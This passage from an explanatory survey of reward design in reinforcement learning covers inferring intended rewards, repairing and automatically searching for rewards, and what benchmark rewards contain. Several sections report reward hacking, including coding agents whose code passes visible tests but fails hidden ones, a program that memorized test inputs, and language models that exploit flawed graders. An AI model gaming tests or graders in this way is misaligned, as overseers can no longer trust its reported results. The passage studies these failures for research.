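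$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The second step uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the intended one:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the written reward. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so an intention does not become more probable merely because almost any reward would have satisfied it.

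The training maps contain no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, and the robot's belief about it stays at the prior. The robot correctly learns something about dirt and grass but nothing about lava.

In the third step, the robot draws a sample of possible weights from this belief and plans as if the worst of them applied at each time step. If the prior allows weights from −1 to 1, the robot treats a lava cell as worth nearly −1 and goes around it.

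Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on small grid maps. Robots using it entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because the robot headed for cells that both identified as the target. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

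The main drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even things the designer would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. The calculation also requires solving a planning problem for every reward considered, and it works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. The experiments didn't use rewards written by people, so they don't test whether the model of the designer is realistic.

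### Looking for the next failure

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, applied this idea to the patching loop by treating each version of the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Their program suggests where to look for failures before they occur. For each environment in a set of possible ones, it estimates how much the designer's next revision would reduce its uncertainty about what the designer wants. It shows the designer the environment with the largest expected reduction, the designer revises the reward to work there, and the program updates its estimate.

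The method was tested on a simplified driving task in which a car merges into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, it found good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. One environment it picked was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, then used the program. There was no true reward to compare with, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards the experts wrote with the program's suggestions caused the fewest violations in new environments. Some of the scenes the experts judged worst violated none of the seven criteria, and in several of these the car narrowly missed something. An automatic test for violations would have passed these scenes, and ordinary patching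 tends to leave such faults behind.

The program needs a way to generate realistic environments, and it searches only among those. It must also solve one planning problem for each pair of possible reward and environment. A hundred of each would mean 10,000 problems per round, which is feasible with a fast planner but not if every problem requires training an agent. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

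### Learning the patch from comparisons

Two of the researchers behind EARS, the method that writes rewards without running any episodes, have also worked on repairing rewards that already exist. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. Each round has four steps:

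1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect episodes from this agent and from a reference policy, which may be a rough imitation of a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers so far, and add it to the original reward.

The correction minimizes this quantity:

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

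$L_{\text{pref}}$ is small when the corrected reward agrees with the person's answers, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode. "Ranked correctly" means ranked correctly by the designer's original reward. The second term discourages changes where that reward was already right.

Under the car's first reward, the trip with the rocking returned 150 and the direct trip returned 100, but a person would choose the direct trip. The correction could add more than 50 to the direct trip or take more than 50 off the other one. The third term penalizes changes to the better episode's reward, so the method lowers the return for rocking. This works well when the reward for bad behaviour is too high, which the researchers think is the usual fault. They shrink both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, over the rounds in case the fault is a different one.

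The tests used Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and a small grid in which the agent waters tomatoes. After two rounds, the method did substantially better than every alternative on three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks, and the method remained competitive even when the reference policy was random.

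All the preferences came, with some noise, from a program that knew the true reward, and each result is the average of only three runs. People might find it much harder to compare two 5,760-step insulin records. There is also a proof that, once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences, among other things, and guarantees little if the reference policy is poor.

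The researchers also checked whether the repairs lasted by training agents for longer on the finished rewards. Performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task, so an automatic patch that works at first can fail with longer training.

### Repairing the tests that coding models train on

Language models that learn to write code often get their reward from a set of tests, and a model can exploit this by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) review more than 50 papers on such rewards. They advise using test results as the main reward wherever the code can run, and all other signals only as shaping.

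One of the systems they describe also rewards good reasoning, but only if the code passes. Suppose passing earns 1 and good reasoning earns up to 1. If the two rewards are added, a well-reasoned program that fails can score as much as a badly reasoned one that works. Making the second reward conditional on the first removes this problem. It doesn't help when the tests are weak, because incorrect code that passes them can still earn both rewards.

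*SpecBench* shows how much visible tests can miss. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. Nearly all the programs passed almost all the visible tests, but with the coding agent Claude Code, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. In an extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" had memorized the test inputs.

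The models didn't train on the visible tests, but the agents repeatedly revised their code to pass them, much as a designer patches a reward until nothing looks wrong. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Adding the hidden tests to the visible set would catch these failures, but measuring any remaining failures would then require a new hidden set. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this repair.

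When the reward is a model of people's preferences, there may be no test to fix. *IR³* (2026) starts from an estimate of such a reward, split into a clean part and a part that the language model has been exploiting, and proposes four repairs:

- train again on the clean part only
- subtract the exploited part, so that the model loses reward for using it
- set a ceiling on the exploited part, with a penalty that rises whenever the model goes over it
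- find responses that already score well on the clean part and poorly on the exploited part, and reinforce those

All four depend on the split. If an exploit ends up in the clean part, each of them rewards it.

A model that stops exploiting a repaired reward may still be able to exploit the next one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* compared three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The researchers probed each model directly for its understanding of a flawed grader. Scores rose after tuning in every family, from 0.62 to 0.74 for Qwen, 0.60 to 0.68 for OLMo and 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama 3. The researchers suggest that tuning strengthens this understanding, while safety training partly keeps models from acting on it.

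## Letting a program search for the reward

A program can repeatedly revise a reward and retrain the agent if the designer supplies a set of possible rewards, a training procedure and a task metric. It returns the reward whose agent scored best on the metric, usually with that agent. The main approaches differ in how they choose the next reward and how much training they do with each one.

| Approach | How the program chooses the next reward | What comes out | Cost |
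|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Tries every reward on a list | One reward | Many training runs for each reward on the list |
| Evolutionary search | Alters the rewards that have scored best so far | One reward and its agent | Hundreds or thousands of full training runs |
| Population-based training | Copies the better agents during training and alters their reward weights | A group of agents whose rewards changed as they trained | One long run for each of a few dozen agents |
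| Meta-gradients | Moves the reward's parameters in the direction that raises the task return after the next policy update | One agent and a learned reward | One run, with extra computation at each update |

### Trying every reward on a list

Singh and colleagues exhaustively searched a list of 3,240 rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty grid. For each reward, the program trained a creature with Q-learning for 75,000 steps, counted the steps on which the creature wasn't hungry, and averaged this count over many grids. It also tried several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best average, so that one bad setting would not make a good reward lose.

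The best reward function the search found was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, respectively. Only rewards with a small thirst penalty beat the best hunger-only reward, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the creature found drinking so rewarding that it ate too rarely.

The simplest reward, a positive number for being fed and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. The researchers suspect the reason is that the creature's value estimates start near zero. If every hungry step gives a reward of −0.05, any action the creature has tried soon has a lower estimate than one it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward of 0 doesn't encourage this exploration. If they are right, the reward the search found did well partly because it suits Q-learning that starts with estimates near zero. Booth and colleagues later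 found that the plain task reward was the best of 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C.

A second experiment tested 54,000 reward functions. The creature could get food only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the creature's 20,000-step life. The best reward function for that version gave hungry states with a half-open box a slightly higher reward than other hungry states. The creature therefore learned to open boxes before they held food, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

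Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as rewards get more complicated. With nine possible values for each number, a reward with four numbers has 6,561 versions, and one with twelve has about 282 billion.

### Evolving rewards

An evolutionary search trains agents on only a small part of the list of candidate rewards. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used *genetic programming*, which evolves small computer programs. The search starts with random programs that compute a reward, trains an agent on each, and scores the agents on the task. It then alters and combines the programs whose agents scored best to make new ones, and repeats. Such a program can use any part of the state, so the designer doesn't have to choose the reward's features in advance. However, the search has to train an agent on each of a very large number of programs,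 most of them useless.

A cheaper alternative is to fix the terms by hand and search only for their weights. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, did this for a robot that drives to a goal using a laser range sensor. The task metric was whether the robot arrived. The reward had six weighted terms, for time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. The search worked as follows:

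1. Draw 100 sets of weights at random and train an agent on each for 5 million steps, all in parallel.
2. When an agent finishes, measure how often it reaches its goal and store the result with its weights.
3. Draw new weights, favouring regions where earlier agents did well, and train another agent.
4. After 1,000 agents, keep the weights that produced the highest score.
5. Fix this reward and run a similar search over the sizes of the agent's neural networks.

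Each agent took about 12 hours to train, and training 1,000 of them took 12 days. Training them one at a time would have taken about 16 months.

The best agent from the search scored 0.90 on the task metric in training, compared with 0.54 for an agent with a hand-tuned reward. In three larger buildings that neither agent had seen, the gap was much smaller (89% against 86.5%). On a second task, following a path, the agent from the search succeeded in 98.7% of trials in the new buildings, and the hand-tuned agent succeeded in 88.3%.

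The weights would be a strange way to state either task. In the reward for reaching a goal, the penalty is 0.12 for a collision and 0.45 for each time step, which lasts a fifth of a second. In the reward for following a path, it is 34 for a collision and 0.035 for a time step. For the same robot, a collision therefore counts as much as about a quarter of a time step in one task and about 970 time steps in the other. The search metric counted collisions only when they kept the robot from its goal or waypoints, so nothing pushed the search toward sensible collision penalties.

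Step 5 scores agents by their return under the reward the search has just found, not by the task metric, so it could select a network that is only better at exploiting that reward.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the same approach to four simulated robots. The program adjusted the weights in each robot's standard reward, which covers progress, effort, impacts and staying alive. The task metric was distance travelled, or height for a humanoid that had to stand up. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time.

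With SAC, tuning the reward worked better than tuning the hyperparameters on all four robots. The gain was small on the simpler ones but reached 489% for the walking humanoid. With PPO, tuning the reward worked better on two of the four. The 489% probably overstates the usual advantage, because when Dierkes and colleagues made the same comparison on a humanoid, tuning the reward was only 8% better with SAC and was worse with PPO.

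### Changing the reward while the agent trains

*Population-based training* saves computation by adjusting rewards during training. The program trains a group of agents at once, each with its own reward weights. From time to time, it replaces a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and randomly changes the copy's reward weights. The copy keeps the stronger agent's neural network, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch.

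In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind used this to train agents to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Teams try to carry off each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Winning is the task metric, but the agent gets only one result after thousands of actions.

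The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, which the researchers write as $\rho_t$. Each agent $p$ in a population of 30 had its own function $w_p$ that turned those points into rewards. Training then had two objectives:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the team of agent } p \text{ wins})$$

Reinforcement learning improved each agent's policy on the inner objective, while the copying and mutation improved $w_p$ and hyperparameters such as the learning rate on the outer one. Agents played with and against others of similar skill, because a match that one side is certain to win gives little information about either side.

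An agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. One with hand-tuned shaping improved but stopped improving before it matched strong human players. Agents with evolved rewards played much better than those players. On maps new to both sides, two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two humans. After 12 hours of practice against one fixed pair of agents, two professional game testers won only 25% of their games.

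The comparison with hand-tuned shaping doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the agents also had a new memory architecture and trained against a varied population. The program also built its rewards from events that the game's makers had already chosen to award points for.

Population-based training keeps or discards a change to the reward based on how well agents perform fairly soon afterwards, so it may discard a reward that slows learning at first but produces a better agent later. It also changes the reward weights over the course of training, and the final weights suit an agent that has already learned under the earlier ones. A new agent trained only on the final weights might perform much worse.

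### Learning a reward by gradient

Evolutionary methods try changes to the reward and see which ones help, whereas a *meta-gradient* method calculates which change would help. An early version by Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead in a model of their environment. It treated the reward as a parameter of the planning calculation and adjusted it using calculus.

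Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn. Their agent trains on $r + \beta f_\psi$, where $r$ is the task reward and $f_\psi$ is a learned shaping reward, computed by a neural network with parameters $\psi$. Each round makes two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta + a\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\theta, \psi)$$

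$$\psi' = \psi + b\,\nabla_\psi J_{\text{task}}(\theta')$$

$\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are step sizes. $J_{\text{train}}$ is the expected return under the combined reward, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected return under the task reward alone. The first update is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second changes the shaping reward in the direction that would have made the updated policy better at the task.

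$J_{\text{task}}$ doesn't contain $\psi$ directly. The shaping reward affects the task return only by changing $\theta'$, so the second update uses the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\psi J_{\text{task}}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}}(\theta') \;\nabla_\psi \theta'$$

Suppose $\psi$ is a single number, the bonus for closing the gripper on the cube, and the policy also has a single parameter. If raising the bonus by 1 would move the policy's parameter by 0.02 in this update, and raising that parameter by 1 would add 0.5 to the success rate, the gradient is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. It is positive, so the bonus goes up. If closing the gripper early made the arm knock the cube away, the second factor would be negative and the bonus would go down.

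Strictly, the calculation needs new episodes from the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take it, which halves the experience needed.

The experiments covered 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. In most games, the agent with the learned reward did better than the agent trained on the game score alone. However, the plotted results for the new method are the best from up to 24 combinations of two extra settings, while the agent without a learned reward used standard settings, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

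This method has trouble with the sparse rewards that make shaping necessary. If the arm never lifts the cube, the task return is zero in every episode, and so is the estimated gradient for $\psi$. The shaping reward then doesn't change, so the designer needs another way to get a first success.

The method also misses long-term effects, because it evaluates the shaping reward by its effect on a single policy update. A bonus for exploring may lower the task return for the next hundred updates and raise it afterwards, so the method would remove it. This error is called *truncation bias*. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reduces it by running $N$ policy updates before each change to the reward and differentiating through all of them. It also trains a value function to estimate the task return over the rest of the agent's life, much as bootstrapping makes up for a time limit.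 A larger $N$ uses more memory, because the program must keep a record of every update.

That paper's method learns one reward over many agents' lifetimes on related tasks, and its small experiments suggest that such a reward can encode knowledge about how to explore. The learned rewards also helped types of agents that weren't used to learn them, so a reward found by search isn't always tied to one algorithm.

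Both methods need the gradient of the policy, which some algorithms don't have. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the update so that it needs only example episodes from the current policy, and can therefore work with any learning algorithm.

### Searching with language models

Since 2023, most new systems have used a language model to propose the rewards. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. The program trains an agent on each, scores the agents and gives the model statistics from training, which it uses to revise the rewards. Eureka's standard configuration runs five rounds of 16 rewards, or 80 training runs. Its model can add new terms as well as change weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLREF* that rewriting the whole reward each time loses good terms, which makes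 results rise and fall between rounds. Their system keeps a pool of reusable terms and returns to the previous pool when a round goes badly. On 17 simulated robot tasks, it beat earlier systems by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because each team uses its own tasks, training budget and language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) addresses this with BIRD, a benchmark that runs published methods in one shared program. The paper compares six methods on 21 tasks from four sets of simulated robot environments. Most methods got 40 training runs per search, in five rounds of eight rewards each.

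REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four sets and came second to RDA on the fourth. RDA uses a model to judge images of the robot and does not use the benchmark's score. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. One of them, CARD, trained about a tenth as much as the others and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, on nine tasks with five runs each. Only four clearly helped:

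- using the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate reward, rather than the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the training results
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its own work

If none of the 30 choices helped, about one would still appear to by chance at the 95% level, so the four apparent improvements are probably not all luck. The other 26 may still help on some tasks, since nine tasks are too few to detect small effects. All the tests were on robot control, and the researchers didn't vary the language model.

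Extra rounds of search brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly retune the coefficients. They also measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the human-written reward that came with the benchmark. Over five rounds on ten manipulation tasks, this distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a better score.

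With a budget of 16 training runs, the program did about equally well on seven of the ten manipulation tasks whether it tried 16 rewards at once or revised one reward 16 times. On the other three, which were harder, trying all 16 at once did worst and using more rounds did better, so feedback seems worthwhile mainly when the first attempts fail.

### Searching needs a task metric

With all of these methods, the designer chooses a metric for the search to maximize instead of a reward for the agent to train on. This is often easier, because the metric only has to rank finished agents, so it can depend on the whole episode and doesn't have to guide an untrained agent. Zheng and colleagues' method is stricter, since its metric must be a sum of rewards. Faust and colleagues found that searching with plain distance as the metric produced agents about as good as searching with the standard hand-weighted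 return. On the walking humanoid, it produced agents that went farther.

However, the search will exploit a bad metric just as an agent exploits a bad reward. When Faust and colleagues searched for a reward that would make a humanoid stand up, using the standard return as the metric, the best agent repeatedly stood up and fell over. With height as the metric, the agent rose steadily but only to just above kneeling. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Eureka, which selected rewards by success rate, produced a robot that threw the package there. The metric counted the throw as a success, so further searching with it would not have corrected the behaviour.

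A search can even change its own metric. In the path-following task, Chiang and colleagues scored a robot by the share of waypoints it reached, and they let the search tune how close the robot had to get for a waypoint to count. Under the formula as they wrote it, the search could raise the score by increasing that distance. It settled on a modest 37 centimetres, and the success rates in new buildings suggest that most of the improvement was real. A designer should still fix every number in the metric before the search begins.

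A metric can also be too sparse for the search. Faust and colleagues considered scoring the humanoid by whether it stood up to about 1.4 metres. Few agents managed this, but many reached 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or get onto one knee. A yes-or-no metric would have scored all of these lower heights as failures, giving the program no way to identify promising weights. Measuring height solved that problem, but it also gives credit to an agent that only crouches.

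RDA asks a model to watch the agent, so it doesn't need a numerical metric, and a method for the racing game Gran Turismo also has models compare video clips. The specification then depends on the task description and on what the model can see. In a small BIRD study with two raters, human judgments of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation, but at only 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Some outcomes, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, are difficult to see in a video. The raters weren't necessarily wrong when agreement was low, because a robot can earn some of the benchmark scores without doing the task properly.

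### Overfitting by program

People who tune rewards by hand often overfit them to one algorithm, and programs that search for rewards do the same. For the walking humanoid, the best weights that Faust and colleagues found for SAC put 2.7 times as much weight on forward speed as on impacts. The best weights for PPO put about a quarter as much on speed as on impacts. Each result is the single best from a noisy search, so quite different weights might have done nearly as well, but the searches did not favour weights that would work with both algorithms.

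A program also tries many more rewards than a person would, and picking the best of 1,000 inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best of many checkpoints does. Testing the winning agent on new episodes would correct its score, but only training new agents with the same reward would show whether the reward was good or the first agent was lucky.

Testing each reward across contexts helps here too, but the search time grows in proportion to the number of contexts. At the speed of Chiang and colleagues' search, scoring every reward with three algorithms and two seeds each would take 72 days instead of 12.

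## What standard benchmark rewards contain

Researchers often compare learning algorithms by the return their agents get under a benchmark's own reward, which then serves as both the training reward and the task metric. The meaning of a published score therefore depends on the terms in that reward.

### Four simulated robots

Many of these comparisons use robots that come with Gymnasium and run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Half Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid has arms and legs. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* puts the number of papers that use the set in the hundreds, if not thousands. The documentation pages Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* give these rewards for each step:

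$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{Hopper}} &= H + v - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \\
R_{\text{Half Cheetah}} &= v - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \\
R_{\text{Ant}} &= H + v - 0.5\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F\rVert^2 \\
R_{\text{Humanoid}} &= 5H + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.0000005\,\lVert F\rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

$H$ is 1 while the robot is "healthy", which mostly means that it hasn't fallen, and 0 otherwise. $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared motor commands, and $\lVert F\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared contact forces on the robot's body. (Ant and Humanoid also limit how large the contact term can get.)

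Forward speed is the outcome, the $H$ term is a survival bonus, and the last two terms are penalties. None of the formulas contains guidance, such as a reward for a gripper being near a cube, but the health rule has a similar effect. Hopper's episode ends if its torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Leaning further might make it faster, but the episode ends before an agent can learn whether it does. Half Cheetah has no health rule, and its reward doesn't depend on posture, so a cheetah that slid along on its back would score as well as one that ran at the same speed with the same effort.

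The control cost is harder to classify. A simulated robot uses no real electricity, and the Farama Foundation advises people who load their own robot to start with a control cost weight of 0 and increase it as needed. Its examples put models of two real four-legged robots into the Ant task with weights of 0.001 and 0.05, while Ant's default is 0.5. A weight adjusted this way is closer to guidance than to a real cost.

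The table shows what the weights amount to over a full episode of 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Length of episode | Return for standing still | Return for each metre forward | Largest possible control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 s | about 1,000 | 125 | 3 |
| Half Cheetah | 50 s | 0 | 20 | 600 |
| Ant | 50 s | about 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Humanoid | 15 s | about 5,000 | 83 | 272 |

Hopper's control cost hardly matters, while Ant's can be several times its survival bonus. When commands are drawn uniformly at random from the allowed range, Ant's control cost averages 1.33 per step. This exceeds the survival bonus of 1, so an untrained ant may raise its return by ending the episode early. Humanoid's control cost under random commands averages only about 0.09 per step, against a bonus of 5.

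### What a Hopper score shows

A hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns a return of about 1,000. In the time-limit experiments by Pardo and colleagues, standard PPO without discounting sometimes learned to do this.

Even a score well above 1,000 doesn't reveal how far the robot went. Here are four invented episodes, leaving out the tiny control cost.

| Episode | Steps before a fall | Average speed | Distance | Return |
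|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | never falls | 0 m/s | 0 m | 1,000 |
| Dashes and falls | 250 | 3 m/s | 6 m | 1,000 |
| Hops slowly | never falls | 1 m/s | 8 m | 2,000 |
| Hops fast and falls | 500 | 3 m/s | 12 m | 2,000 |

The robot that covers six metres in two seconds and then falls gets the same return as the one that never moves. The slow hopper in the third row is better than the fast one in the fourth if the task is to stay up, and worse if the task is to cover ground, but the return doesn't distinguish between them.

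High scores are stronger evidence that a robot is moving forward. Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper, and a robot that stays up for the full eight seconds must average 2.8 metres a second to reach it.

The bonus also distorts percentage comparisons between returns. If one algorithm averages 1,500 on Hopper and another averages 2,000, the second scores a third higher, but if neither robot falls, the second robot hops twice as fast. The effect is larger on Humanoid. A humanoid that returns 5,500 without falling may have moved at only 0.4 metres a second, while a return of 10,000 takes about 4 metres a second, so a robot can score 55% as much as another while moving at a tenth of the speed.

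### Bounded rewards and staged rewards

The DeepMind Control Suite, another common set of simulated control tasks, keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore earn at most 1,000 in 1,000 steps on any task, so it is reasonable to average scores across tasks. The Suite's humanoid reward is based on targets for height and speed. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the Suite's humanoid task, sets a standing height of 1.4, a walking speed of 1 and a running speed of 10. Exceeding the target speed earns nothing extra, so it can't make up for falling over half the time, whereas in Gymnasium's Humanoid extra speed always adds reward.

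HumanoidBench, a newer benchmark, multiplies its reward terms instead of adding them. Its walking reward is the product of factors for posture, speed toward 1 metre a second, and low effort. One factor near zero brings the whole reward near zero, so a robot can't sacrifice posture for speed as easily as it could with a sum.

Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks, uses staged rewards. Its original developers wrote a pick-and-place reward with terms for reaching the object, grasping it and moving it to its goal, then adapted that reward to the other tasks. The reaching task, for example, kept only the reaching term. The reaching and grasping terms are guidance, as in the cube example, and the benchmark records the outcome separately as a success flag. Researchers report the success rate because, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* explains,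 the size of the reward doesn't directly show how successful a policy is.

### Rewards that changed between versions

Researchers often copy a rival method's score from an earlier paper, which assumes that the benchmark hasn't changed since. Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots are now in their fifth version, not counting version 0, and several of the changes affected the reward:

- Before version 5, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid earned the survival bonus even on an unhealthy step. Under the default rules that step ends the episode, so the error was worth one extra bonus per fall. Farama Foundation still reports faster learning after the fix.
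- Humanoid's contact cost was always 0 in version 4, because of a bug.
- Ant's contact cost was off by default in version 4 and is always on in version 5.
- In versions 2 and 3, the contact forces on Ant and Humanoid could read zero if the user had a newer release of the simulator. The users who reported this in GitHub's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* pointed out that the reward then depended on which release of MuJoCo was installed.

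The contact cost itself is small, subtracting at most about 39 points from an Ant episode's return under version 5's default settings. The zero readings may have mattered more because they left information out of the agent's observations, and contact forces make up 78 of the 105 numbers that the current Ant agent observes.

Other changes affected scores without changing the reward formula. Gym 0.21 slightly changed the Humanoid robot's body, and the Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after the change aren't comparable, even though the environments kept the names Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3. Until version 5, one robot's right foot had less than half the friction of its left.

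Meta-World's switch to rewards between 0 and 10 was a much larger change. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed the gap between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to this rewrite, which followed complaints on the project's GitHub page. Besides the ten-task comparison, McLean and colleagues reran the same three methods on all 50 tasks, with these success rates in percent:

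| Method | As published | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

MOORE's published score is about 12 points higher than Soft Modularization's. When both methods use the same reward, they score within a point of each other, whichever of the two rewards it is. As on the ten tasks, part of the published gap comes from the reward. But MOORE's published 72.9 is also well above its score in both reruns, so the rest of the gap may come from differences in implementation or from chance.

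McLean and colleagues think the old reward is harder to learn from because its scale varies so much between tasks. A single value function has to predict returns for all of them, and its prediction errors were much larger with the old reward. RL², which feeds an agent its own past rewards so that it can adapt to new tasks, also did much worse with the old reward, probably because it received the raw values. MAML doesn't take rewards as an input, and its results hardly changed. As a result, MAML looks better than RL² on the old reward, but the two tie on the new one.

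The team kept both rewards and made the user choose one, instead of writing a third. This keeps old results reproducible, as long as papers state which reward they used.

### Scores and human judgment

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with human ratings of agents' behaviour. Two of the paper's researchers watched 257 video clips of trained agents on 22 tasks. On five-point scales, they rated how completely the agent did the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

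In the table, scores and completion ratings run from 0 to 1. The last column is the rank correlation between them, with a 95% interval.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
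| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

Meta-World's score comes from its success flag, and the raters mostly agreed with it. In Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient with tasks such as eating, the raters were more generous than the score. They could see the arm reach the person but often couldn't see whether the tool touched the right place. One robot scored well under the benchmark's own reward for scratching an itch, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

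HumanoidBench has the opposite problem, because the *reference reward* that comes with the benchmark scored policies more generously than the raters did. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Several of the methods that produced the policies choose between candidate rewards by the return under the reference reward, so their search favoured policies that exploit it.

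The reward itself allows hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, even though it multiplies its terms and includes posture. Because reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, the researchers ruled out training as the cause by writing a simple control program by hand for each behaviour. Both programs earned a reference reward comparable to the learned policies'.

On HumanoidBench, raters gave low marks for completion as well as naturalness. A walking benchmark need not require a natural gait, so the robot that hops backward could arguably pass if it reaches its destination, but the one that rocks in place isn't walking.

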